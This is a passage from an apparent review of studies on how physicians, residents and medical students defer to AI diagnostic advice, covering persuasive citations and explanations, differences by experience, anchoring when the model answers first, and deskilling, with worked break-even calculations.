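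The physician study also made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. Software highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians had to judge every passage before they could revise an answer. A doctor using a medical search tool can see that an answer has references without opening any of them. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a familiar name could make a wrong answer more convincing. They also used only questions from the 45% for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, so the study does not cover cases where it rated the evidence insufficient.

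### When the trade is worth making

Even with those doubts, the rates can be used to work out when a citation that looks supportive does more good than harm. Suppose that exactly one of the two, physician or model, is right about a case, and let q be the share of such cases in which it is the model. If physicians behave as they did in this study, apparent support raises the correct adoption rate by 43 percentage points (from 34% to 77%) and lowers the correct resistance rate by 57 (from 92% to 35%):

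change in correct answers = 0.43q − 0.57(1 − q)

Apparent support helps on balance only if the model is the one that is right in more than about 57% of these cases (q > 0.57).

In the study, the model was right in 171 of 219 (78%), well above that threshold. In the opening section's invented example with the weaker model, q is 29% (10 of 35), which is below the threshold.

| Share of these cases in which the model is right | Physician correct with apparent support (per 100) | Physician correct without it (per 100) |
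|---|---|---|
| 78% (the study) | 68 | 47 |
| 57% (break-even) | 59 | 59 |
| 29% (the weaker model) | 47 | 75 |

The break-even point is imprecise because the resistance rates are based on 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. Using the most or least favourable ends of those intervals moves the break-even point to about 38% or 66%. The study's 78% is above both figures, so if the association is causal, citations that looked supportive probably helped these physicians overall.

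The calculation gives every answer equal weight. If losing a correct diagnosis does twice as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even point rises to about 73%. If it does three times as much harm, the break-even point is 80%, slightly above the study's figure. A hospital could reasonably accept this trade-off for mild rashes but not for suspected melanoma.

q also depends on who is using the model. When a general practitioner disagrees with a strong model about an unfamiliar skin disease, the practitioner will usually be wrong, so a persuasive citation will mostly help. When an experienced dermatologist disagrees with the same model about a common condition, the model could easily be wrong more often, in which case a persuasive citation would mostly do harm.

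Better search should make the tool right more often, which raises q, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch. A system that finds more relevant passages will probably give fewer wrong answers with visibly weak citations, which physicians in this study almost always resisted. A larger share of its remaining errors would then cite a passage that seems to support them, and physicians kept the right answer in only about a third of such cases.

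## Are trainees more easily led than experienced clinicians?

Trainees know less than experienced clinicians, so they should find it harder to reject a wrong argument, but they also have fewer correct judgements to lose. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 cases. A student who would get 20 of them right alone and gives up half of those answers loses 10 correct diagnoses. A consultant who would get 80 right and gives up a quarter loses 20. The student is more easily led, with a correct resistance rate of 50% against the consultant's 75%, but the consultant's accuracy falls twice as far. Studies that report only the fall in accuracy therefore can't show which group is more easily led.

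### Skin images shown to the public, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised version published in Nature Medicine, August 2026) is the largest comparison across levels of training. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible skin diseases for each photograph, with no list to choose from. Another 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. Every participant saw 12 images.

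An image-recognition system made the predictions, and participants saw them in one of four formats. Some saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. GPT-4V's explanations therefore supported diagnoses made by a different system.

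The researchers also varied when people saw the prediction. In half of the design, people answered alone and then revised with the prediction in view. In the other half, they saw the prediction before their first answer and then reconsidered with it hidden.

Members of the public saw 12 images, and the system was right on 10 of them. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with its help, but the gain depended on the format and on whether the system's prediction was right.

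| What the public saw | Change when the prediction was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the published version, gives the same results for written explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

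Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the system was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, they do more good than harm if the system is right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 95% confidence interval for the researchers' adjusted estimate ran from 0.3 to 9.3 points.

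One wrong prediction labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, which a reader without medical training would be unlikely to know. GPT-4V rarely described features that were not there. More often, it applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous or partly visible ones. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

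By contrast, wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy in any of the four formats, which Columbia DBMI attributes to their expertise. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the system's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Written explanations also seemed to help physicians less than a bare prediction did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. The bare prediction's advantage was 8.1 points, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 20.7). However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than without any help (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08).

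### How much the physicians had to lose

Physicians had to name a disease from a photograph without the patient's age, history or examination, and their unaided accuracy was only 11.5%. If they were about as accurate on the images that the system got wrong, its advice could have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most about 11.5 points. The public's accuracy started near 70% on a two-option question, so it could fall much further.

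The physicians also had few correct diagnoses to lose. Each saw on average two or three wrong predictions, or about 380 across the whole group. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have diagnosed about 44 of those images correctly on their own, or 11 per format. Losing three or four of those 11 would mean a correct resistance rate of about 70%, but it would lower accuracy in that format by only about four points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

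Accuracy also can't show whether a physician moved from one wrong diagnosis to another. Without help, physicians were wrong almost nine times out of ten, and if they replaced their own mistake with the system's, their score stayed the same. Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this problem in the Spanish consultations by comparing physicians' answers with the assistant's mistakes.

The physicians' lists of diagnoses give another reason to suspect influence that the accuracy figures don't capture. The share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose by 43.5 points, about twice the rise for first choices, so physicians seem often to have added the system's diagnosis below their own. If they did the same with wrong predictions, they would have added a wrong disease without removing the right one. That wouldn't lower accuracy in the experiment, but in a clinic it might lead to an unnecessary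 test.

They were cautious about good advice too. With help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the system. Some of their resistance to wrong predictions may therefore reflect a general reluctance to change their minds. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were similarly reluctant when no citation seemed to support the answer.

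### The label "deferential"

The medical students are a fairer comparison for the physicians than the public is, because the students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they got every image wrong when the system was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Expertise in skin disease made a difference of similar size.

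However, people can earn this label without deferring to anyone. Take a physician who ignores the system completely and has an 11.5% chance of getting each image right:

chance of no correct answers in two images = 0.885² = 78%

chance of no correct answers in three images = 0.885³ = 69%

If half of the physicians saw two wrong predictions and half saw three, about 74% of those who ignored the system would still count as deferential. For students whose chance of being right was 8.4% per image, the figure would be about 80%. A three-point gap in skill could therefore produce the whole difference between the groups, even if students and physicians were equally independent.

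This calculation assumes that everyone in a group is equally skilled and that the images are equally hard. It shows only that the label isn't enough to determine whether students were more deferential. The researchers list adjustments for expertise in skin disease and years of experience, among other characteristics, but not for unaided accuracy.

The same problem affects another finding, summarised by Zewe, that the most deferential users were the weakest without help. A more skilled participant is more likely to get at least one of the difficult images right and so avoid the label. The label is more informative for the public, because a person with 70% accuracy who ignored the system would get both of its mistakes wrong only about 9% of the time. Deferential members of the public were right 65.8% of the time unaided, compared with 72.5% for the rest, which is some evidence that weaker judges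 defer more.

Xu and colleagues report that physicians also deferred more when they saw the prediction first. The largest increase was 19 points, among those given written explanations. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 people in each group, so 19 points represents three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders.

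The physicians had only six years of practice on average, and some had just one, so the results give little evidence about how a consultant with 20 years' experience would differ from a resident.

### Experience in mammograms and ear images

The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described earlier, gives stronger evidence that experience protects, because its participants had more correct readings to lose. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) gives the mammogram results by experience.

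| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be right as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than not.

Even here, skill and deference are hard to separate. Both groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but the inexperienced radiologists might have scored much lower without it. If so, some of their wrong ratings might have been wrong without any suggestion. The 23-point gap in the difference column can't be attributed to deference alone without unaided ratings of the same mammograms. The experiment also can't show whether experience helps doctors resist a well-written argument.

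*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear disease from images of eardrums, with suggestions from a made-up AI system. Average accuracy was 63%, well above that of the physicians in the skin study. Wrong suggestions generally lowered accuracy, but they did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from the suggestions. The least experienced physicians improved most.

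Roy and colleagues cite a less reassuring study, by Povyakalo and colleagues, of earlier software for detecting cancer on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An average over all readers would have hidden that drop. The most discriminating readers had more accuracy to lose, as did the consultant in the opening example.

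### When a student is right and the model is wrong

Trials of language models with medical students mostly find large benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 68 students in Marburg, Germany, worked through three vignettes in early 2025. Students with ChatGPT-4o and ordinary resources put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students with ordinary resources only. ChatGPT's own answers were right 71.6% of the time, slightly less often than those of the students who used it.

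The harm was concentrated in one vignette, about a 20-year-old woman with a four-month history of rheumatoid arthritis symptoms. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 correctly named rheumatoid arthritis before consulting the chatbot, but only 18 did afterwards. The number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis rose from one to 13.

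Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer. The patient's age and four-month history were enough to reject the suggestion, so the other students could have caught the mistake with one well-chosen question. A rheumatologist would probably recognise this kind of error immediately, but the trial included no rheumatologists for comparison.

These counts imply that students who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer about two-thirds of the time at best. That is close to the 64.6% correct resistance rate among the dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and the physicians' rate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Still, the results suggest that students are not unusual in this respect, since qualified doctors also give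 up many correct answers. Of ChatGPT's 29 wrong first diagnoses in the trial, 28 were for this one vignette, so a different mistake could easily have produced a different rate among students.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave a larger group of 185 second-year students a single case and had them rank their diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst alone gained most, though they also had the most room to improve. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without the chatbot.

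Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. Apparently they could tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. Students can't learn from such an experience when to trust the chatbot unless someone later tells them the right answer.

### A trial in which only wrong explanations had an effect

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 students who had barely started clinical training answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third of the students had no explanations, a third read correct ones written by AI, and a third read misleading ones that the researchers had made plausible, often by using true premises to support a false conclusion. Solan (2026) reports the main figures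 in *Study*.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–3) | Wrong answers that chose the misleading explanation's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm this group more than correct ones help it. But the students without explanations scored 21%, about what guessing would give on questions with five options. They had very little knowledge for a false explanation to override, and accuracy could fall by at most 21 points, however persuasive the text was.

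Misleading explanations lowered students' accuracy by 12 percentage points, but that figure greatly understates how far the students were led. With the explanations, they chose the wrong answer that the text supported about 64% of the time (91% of their answers were wrong, and 70% of those were the supported one). Without explanations, they chose the same answer about 20% of the time, a difference of about 44 points.

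That makes it hard to understand why correct explanations raised students' scores by only two points. If students without much knowledge followed a plausible argument so readily, correct arguments should have helped them by a similar amount, and in Marburg correct advice did help students a great deal. The correct and misleading explanations may have differed in how clearly they pointed to an answer, although the researchers kept their length and format similar. Although the trial is good evidence that misleading text can steer beginners, this unexplained difference makes it weak evidence that correct text can't help them.

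### Stronger and weaker students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied how differences in competence among students affect their response to an AI's explanation. For each of 15 patients, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital spread 100 points across five drug options according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then received advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and could redistribute their points. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also read its explanation.

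The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. At GPT-4o's actual accuracy, that is a net gain of about 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the paper, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would reduce the net gain to about 1.9. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but their size evidently depends on the analysis.

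Students who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most from reasons for wrong advice (12.4 points) and gained only 3.6 points from reasons for right advice. With advice that is right 73% of the time, reading the reasons would leave these students slightly worse off. Weaker students who were overconfident gained 9.9 points from reasons for right advice, about four times what they lost from reasons for wrong advice.

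This fits the distinction between having a correct answer and being able to defend it. A student who chooses the right drug but is unsure of it can be argued out of that choice, while one who is sure of the wrong drug may be argued into the right one. Khanna and colleagues call these two groups humble experts and overconfident novices, but every participant was a student, and many would have been less competent than a practising doctor. A specialist who knows why the other drugs are unsuitable may be much harder to persuade.

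Students treated reasons as strong evidence that the advice was right. Judging by their revised answers, they treated explained advice as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures exceed the advice's true accuracy, but the nine-point gap shows that students could partly tell right advice from wrong.

### Residents

Residents matter more than students for patient safety because they make decisions about patients, often at night while the senior doctor is at home. The student trials can't substitute for trials of residents, and the available results on residents come mainly from studies of AI that interprets images.

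In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three inexperienced residents looked for fractures on children's X-rays, first alone and then with AI. The AI's reading led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, so their accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. Alone, they had been right in about 87% of patients, and they kept nearly all of those diagnoses. They may have kept them because they resisted wrong readings or because the AI seldom contradicted them when they were right.

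Trainees' confidence may change more readily than their answers. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. Nobody reassessed the mammograms without AI, so some of these changes could come from looking twice.

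A rise in confidence matters for trainees because doubt often prompts them to call a senior colleague. In the Marburg trial, average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after students used ChatGPT. Before using it, more confident students were more often right. Afterwards, confidence had no detectable relationship with accuracy, though the estimate was imprecise. Average confidence still roughly matched average accuracy, but a supervisor could no longer use a student's confidence to tell which cases needed checking.

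### How trainees use models

Most medical students now use language models, mainly for studying. *Performance of multimodal large language models* cites surveys from 2025 that put the share between 62.9% and 87.4%. For *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 177 students in the United States in late 2024 and found that 157 had used ChatGPT. About three-quarters of these users had asked it to explain difficult concepts, and 42.7% had used it to generate a differential diagnosis. Thirty-three, including 19 first- or second-year students, had used it to help write clinical notes.

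Nearly half of the students who used ChatGPT checked its answers half the time or less. Those who said they understood AI at least moderately well were more likely to check often. The survey's response rate was only about 2.3%, and the students who replied may be more interested in AI than most, so these proportions may not hold for other students.

Studying with a model carries a different risk from consulting one about a single patient, because a student who learns a wrong rule may repeat the mistake with every similar patient until someone corrects it.

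### Errors that remain after the model has gone

In 2023, Vicente and Matute tested whether people carry an AI system's errors into their own work. Participants acted as clinicians and classified tissue samples with help from a biased system. After the help ended, they kept making the same kind of mistake as the system.

A later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same kind of task with 175 university students, whose average age was 18.5. They had to detect an invented disease called Lyndsay Syndrome from the proportions of dark pink and light yellow cells in each sample. The researchers varied what they told participants about the system's error rate, to see whether a warning would make them adopt less of its bias.

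These experiments are unusual because they measure behaviour after the AI's help is withdrawn, when deference to its current output can't explain the errors. But the disease was fictitious, so participants knew nothing about it beforehand. A medical student can usually correct a false rule using textbooks, lectures and real patients. The experiments most closely resemble the case of a student who first learns about a rare disease from a model's answer and may not see it again for years. The AI also supplied classifications, not arguments, and participants were tested soon afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long a persuasively argued medical error would last.

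### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Teachers also worry that trainees who rely on models may never learn to reason through a case. Researchers distinguish deskilling, in which doctors lose an ability they once had, from never-skilling, in which trainees don't acquire it, and mis-skilling, in which they learn it wrongly. Abdulnour and colleagues set out these risks for medical training in 2025. An editorial in BMJ Evidence Based Medicine, summarised by the BMJ Group, also warns that trainees may hand over their reasoning to AI. Both are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of trainees' skills.

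The best-known data on deskilling concern experienced doctors. In a 2025 study in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres introduced image-reading AI, and in about 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the result wouldn't show whether a student who uses a language model will fail to learn diagnosis, because these doctors had already learned to find the growths themselves and the AI marked suspicious areas on a screen without giving reasons.

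Direct evidence about trainees is limited and mixed. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, describe a study in which frequent users of AI rated their own critical thinking slightly lower. They also cite a meta-analysis in which teaching with AI appeared to improve critical thinking and clinical reasoning, but with very low certainty. They share the concern that AI may erode reasoning skills, but caution that none of the studies they cite is direct evidence that it does.

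*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study by Xin and colleagues with more encouraging results. The study followed 372 senior medical students who used diagnostic AI on hospital rotations under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported understanding it better, and those who reported better understanding tended to score higher for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may partly explain why these results differ from those of the trial by Teng and colleagues, in which students worked alone.

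Xin and colleagues also studied different tools: image readers and decision aids built into patient records. More motivated students may have both used these tools more and improved faster. The scores came from students' own answers to questionnaires, and the students in Hayden's experiment couldn't reliably tell when a chatbot had made them less accurate. A student could therefore sincerely report better reasoning after a year with AI and still do worse on a new patient without it.

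## Does it matter whether the clinician or the model answers first?

Clinicians who have already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's, while those who read the model's answer first have to form a view with that answer in mind. Researchers can test for anchoring by giving one group the model's advice before they record a diagnosis and another group the same advice afterwards.

### How far an expert's estimate moves

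The effect of advice is easiest to measure when the judgement is a number. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and the threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

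Suppose the true figure is 20%. A pathologist first estimates 18%, sees an AI estimate of 38% and settles on 28%. The formula from the opening section then gives:

weight of advice = (28 − 18) ÷ (38 − 18) = 0.5

The pathologist moved only halfway towards the model's figure, but that was enough to cross the threshold and turn a correct decision into a wrong one. With a weight of 0.3, the final estimate would have been 24% and the decision would still have been correct. Anchoring can therefore reverse an expert's decision even when the expert doesn't accept the model's figure.

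Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other laboratory professional, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The AI was an image-recognition system that detected and counted cells. It displayed its estimate with the detected cells marked and some example images, but no written argument. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which the researchers had not planted.

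Across 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they abandoned a correct judgement. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average distance from the true value from about 14 percentage points to 12. This can happen because many improvements don't affect the decision. For example, if the true value is 40%, moving an estimate from 60% to 45% makes it much more accurate, but both estimates are on the correct side of the 25% threshold.

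The automation bias rate of about 7% given earlier is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Wrong advice must therefore have overturned more than 7% of the correct judgements it contradicted. If there were 150 such judgements, for example, it overturned about a quarter of them.

The experts distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away.

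These weights may partly reflect ordinary inconsistency. The experts made their assisted estimates two weeks after their unaided ones, and nobody repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day might estimate 27% two weeks later without any help. A second look may also bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI estimate, which would inflate the 0.74. A second look explains the 0.30 less well, because moving towards worse advice often meant moving away from the truth. The 0.30 is therefore better evidence that the AI's estimates themselves influenced the experts.

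### Time pressure and experience

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 under this time pressure and 0.41 without it. In each condition, 19 correct judgements were overturned. The final estimates in these cases were on average 28 percentage points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it, but with so few cases the difference is only suggestive. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

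Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and grouped experience into four bands. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band, so someone with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. However, only two participants were in the lowest band, and lower reliance means using less of the AI's advice whether it is good or bad.

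The experiment measures how strongly the AI's figure influenced the experts, but it doesn't test whether order changes that influence, because every expert worked alone first. Testing this would require another group that gave a fresh estimate and then saw the AI's figure immediately afterwards.

### A language model as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which clinicians and a language model gave their opinions. They recruited 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Thirty-nine were residents and the rest were fully qualified. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in their 2024 trial of GPT-4.

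The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician but did not train it further. They told it to analyse the case independently, then produce a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians answered each case using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They read its analysis, then kept or revised their answers. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted in the case at the start and saw the model's analysis before giving their own answers.

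| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Second-opinion group, before seeing the model's analysis | 75% |
| Second-opinion group, after seeing it | 82% |
| First-opinion group | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

As in the 2024 trial, the scores are marks for the whole answer, not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

The two orders did not differ reliably in overall score. After adjustment, the first-opinion group scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller difference that still matters.

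The difference was larger for the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, which are the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient. On these parts, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and it used a simpler test that, unlike the main analysis, didn't allow for each physician answering several cases. The result is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the model should go first.

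Factors other than order may also have caused some of the difference. The second-opinion group saw the comparison table automatically, while for the first-opinion group it was optional. Six physicians, all in the second-opinion group, did not follow the instructions on every case, and the system left out the joint analysis in 10% of that group's cases. The model's analysis also changed when its input included the physician's answers, which the next section covers.

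The gains over conventional resources are also hard to interpret. Physicians in the second-opinion group rose from 75% to 82% when they reconsidered the case with the model, but no group reconsidered it without the model. The first-opinion group never worked without the model, so its 85% can be compared only with other physicians' first answers.

### What anchoring on a good model looks like

Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for cases in which the model was wrong. This is a serious gap because anchoring on a source that is usually right improves the average score. If the physicians in the first-opinion group anchored more strongly on the model, they would have done better on most cases and worse on the few that the model got wrong. Their higher score on diagnoses and next steps is compatible with that pattern. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model's conclusions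 may be more persuasive when clinicians see them first, and cite earlier work which found that radiologists anchored on AI findings shown before they made their own assessment.

The second-opinion group gives a partial view of the harm. After physicians read the model's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases). Eleven of the 12 falls were one point out of four. Some of these falls, and some of the 23 one-point gains, could reflect inconsistent marking, because the markers discussed a case only when their total scores differed by more than two points.

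Even if all 12 falls were real, calculating how often people correctly resisted the model would require separate results for its wrong answers. Physicians also seemed to defer more when they saw the prediction first in the skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, but those groups were very small.

### Early and late lists in older decision aids

Deciding first seems safer because it leaves the clinician with an independent judgement to defend, but it may also make the model's advice less useful. Research on older decision aids found that advice helped when it came early and made little difference when it came late. Spitzer and colleagues cite a British trial with this result and suggest that explanations from a language model may also work best early in the diagnostic process, though they did not vary the timing in their own experiment.

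The British trial included 297 family doctors, who diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short description of each patient, then asked for any other information they wanted. One group had no help. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A third asked their questions and gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of conditions they had not ruled out. The doctors without help were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69% and those with the late list in 65%. Only the early list made a statistically significant difference.

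*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the British trial with 150 doctors in Greece. The early list multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31). A doctor who would be right half the time unaided would be right about 63% of the time with the early list. As in Britain, doctors who received the list late rarely changed their diagnosis. For the two countries combined, the early list multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.40.

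One explanation is that doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds and then ask questions to test them. An early list can add a disease before this process begins, whereas doctors who see the list late have to reopen a case they consider settled in order to use it. However, the early list did not detectably change how many questions the British doctors asked or how long they took, so its effect on their reasoning remains unclear.

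### Why these lists differ from a model's answer

The lists in these trials were less likely to cause anchoring than a language model's usual answer. They contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order and without arguments, so nothing drew the doctor to one in particular. They also always included the correct diagnosis. Such a list works mainly as a reminder. The resident whose patient had recurrent fevers would have seen heart valve infection listed beside Still's disease at the start, while there was time to order blood cultures. A model that opens with a well-argued case for Still's disease could instead draw the resident's attention away from the infection.

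A model's list can also leave out the right answer, as GPT-4's did in four of the 20 radiology cases used by Spitzer and colleagues. In those cases, a radiologist who saw the list first would have started with only wrong suggestions.

The choice of cases also favoured early help. In each British case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, so the obvious first guess was often wrong. Doctors gain less from an early list of possible diagnoses when their first guess is right, as it is with many everyday complaints. The list may even make them less careful. In later experiments, British family doctors who saw their own first guess on the list seemed to ask for less information and become more certain of that guess, though most of the effects were not statistically significant.

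### Late advice that clinicians did use

The trial by Everett and colleagues shows that clinicians sometimes act on advice they receive after giving their own answer. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 physicians never asked the model a follow-up question, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its analysis.

The form of the advice may explain why the physicians used it when the family doctors did not. The late list in the earlier trials named diseases that the doctor had not ruled out, but gave no reason to prefer any of them. GPT-4 ranked its diagnoses, gave arguments for them and commented on the physician's own suggestions. The physicians also had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise their answers, and they knew from the start that they would get a second opinion. Nobody has tested these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.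 If the arguments made the difference, wrong arguments might also overcome the protection of answering first.

### When each order does better

These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, and more influence helps only if the advice is right often enough. An invented example shows how this works. Take 100 cases in which either the clinician working alone or the model would be right, but not both. Compare three ways of working:

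- The clinician sees the model's answer first and ends up agreeing with it in 70% of cases, whether it is right or wrong.
- The clinician answers first and rarely revises, switching in 30% of cases, whether the model is right or wrong.
- The clinician answers first and then checks each disagreement, switching in 60% of cases when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong.

| Cases in which the model is right (of 100) | Correct when the model goes first | Correct when the clinician goes first and rarely revises | Correct when the clinician goes first and checks |
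|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 68 | 32 | 61 |
| 80 | 62 | 38 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 20 | 38 | 62 | 76 |

A clinician who rarely revises does better than one who sees the model first only if the model is wrong in more than half of these cases. The clinician who checks does better than the one who sees the model first unless the model is right in more than about 83 of the 100. The argument for answering first is therefore much stronger if doing so makes clinicians more selective as well as harder to influence.

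The family doctors who received the list late behaved like the clinician who rarely revises. Their list always contained the right diagnosis, so by ignoring it they missed much of the benefit and avoided little harm. The physicians in the second-opinion group revised more often and mostly for the better, but GPT-4 outscored them on these cases, so even switching to its answer every time would have helped on average. Neither result shows whether answering first made clinicians better at telling good advice from bad. In the pathology study, the AI was badly wrong much more often, and the experts lost more correct decisions through its influence than they gained.

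The best order can also differ between patients seen by the same doctor. A general physician may be right to look at a strong model's suggestions early for an unfamiliar rash, but to decide first about a type of chest infection they treat every week. The doctor also has more reason to answer first if the model's few errors include missed emergencies.

Having the clinician answer first is also useful however persuasive the model is, because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Once the final diagnosis is known, a hospital can use these records to work out how often the model was right when the two disagreed. It needs that figure to decide whether the clinician or the model should answer first.

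## What happens when the clinician and the model influence each other?

A clinician who consults a language model often gives it an opinion along with the facts. The resident in the opening example might describe the young patient's fevers and add that Still's disease seems likely. If the model bases its answer on that hunch, the resident may mistake their own idea, now better worded, for independent confirmation. They then become surer, and their next question assumes the diagnosis is right. Many conversations probably start this way, since most of the AI users in the hospital survey by Bagla and colleagues had asked for help confirming a diagnosis they already suspected.

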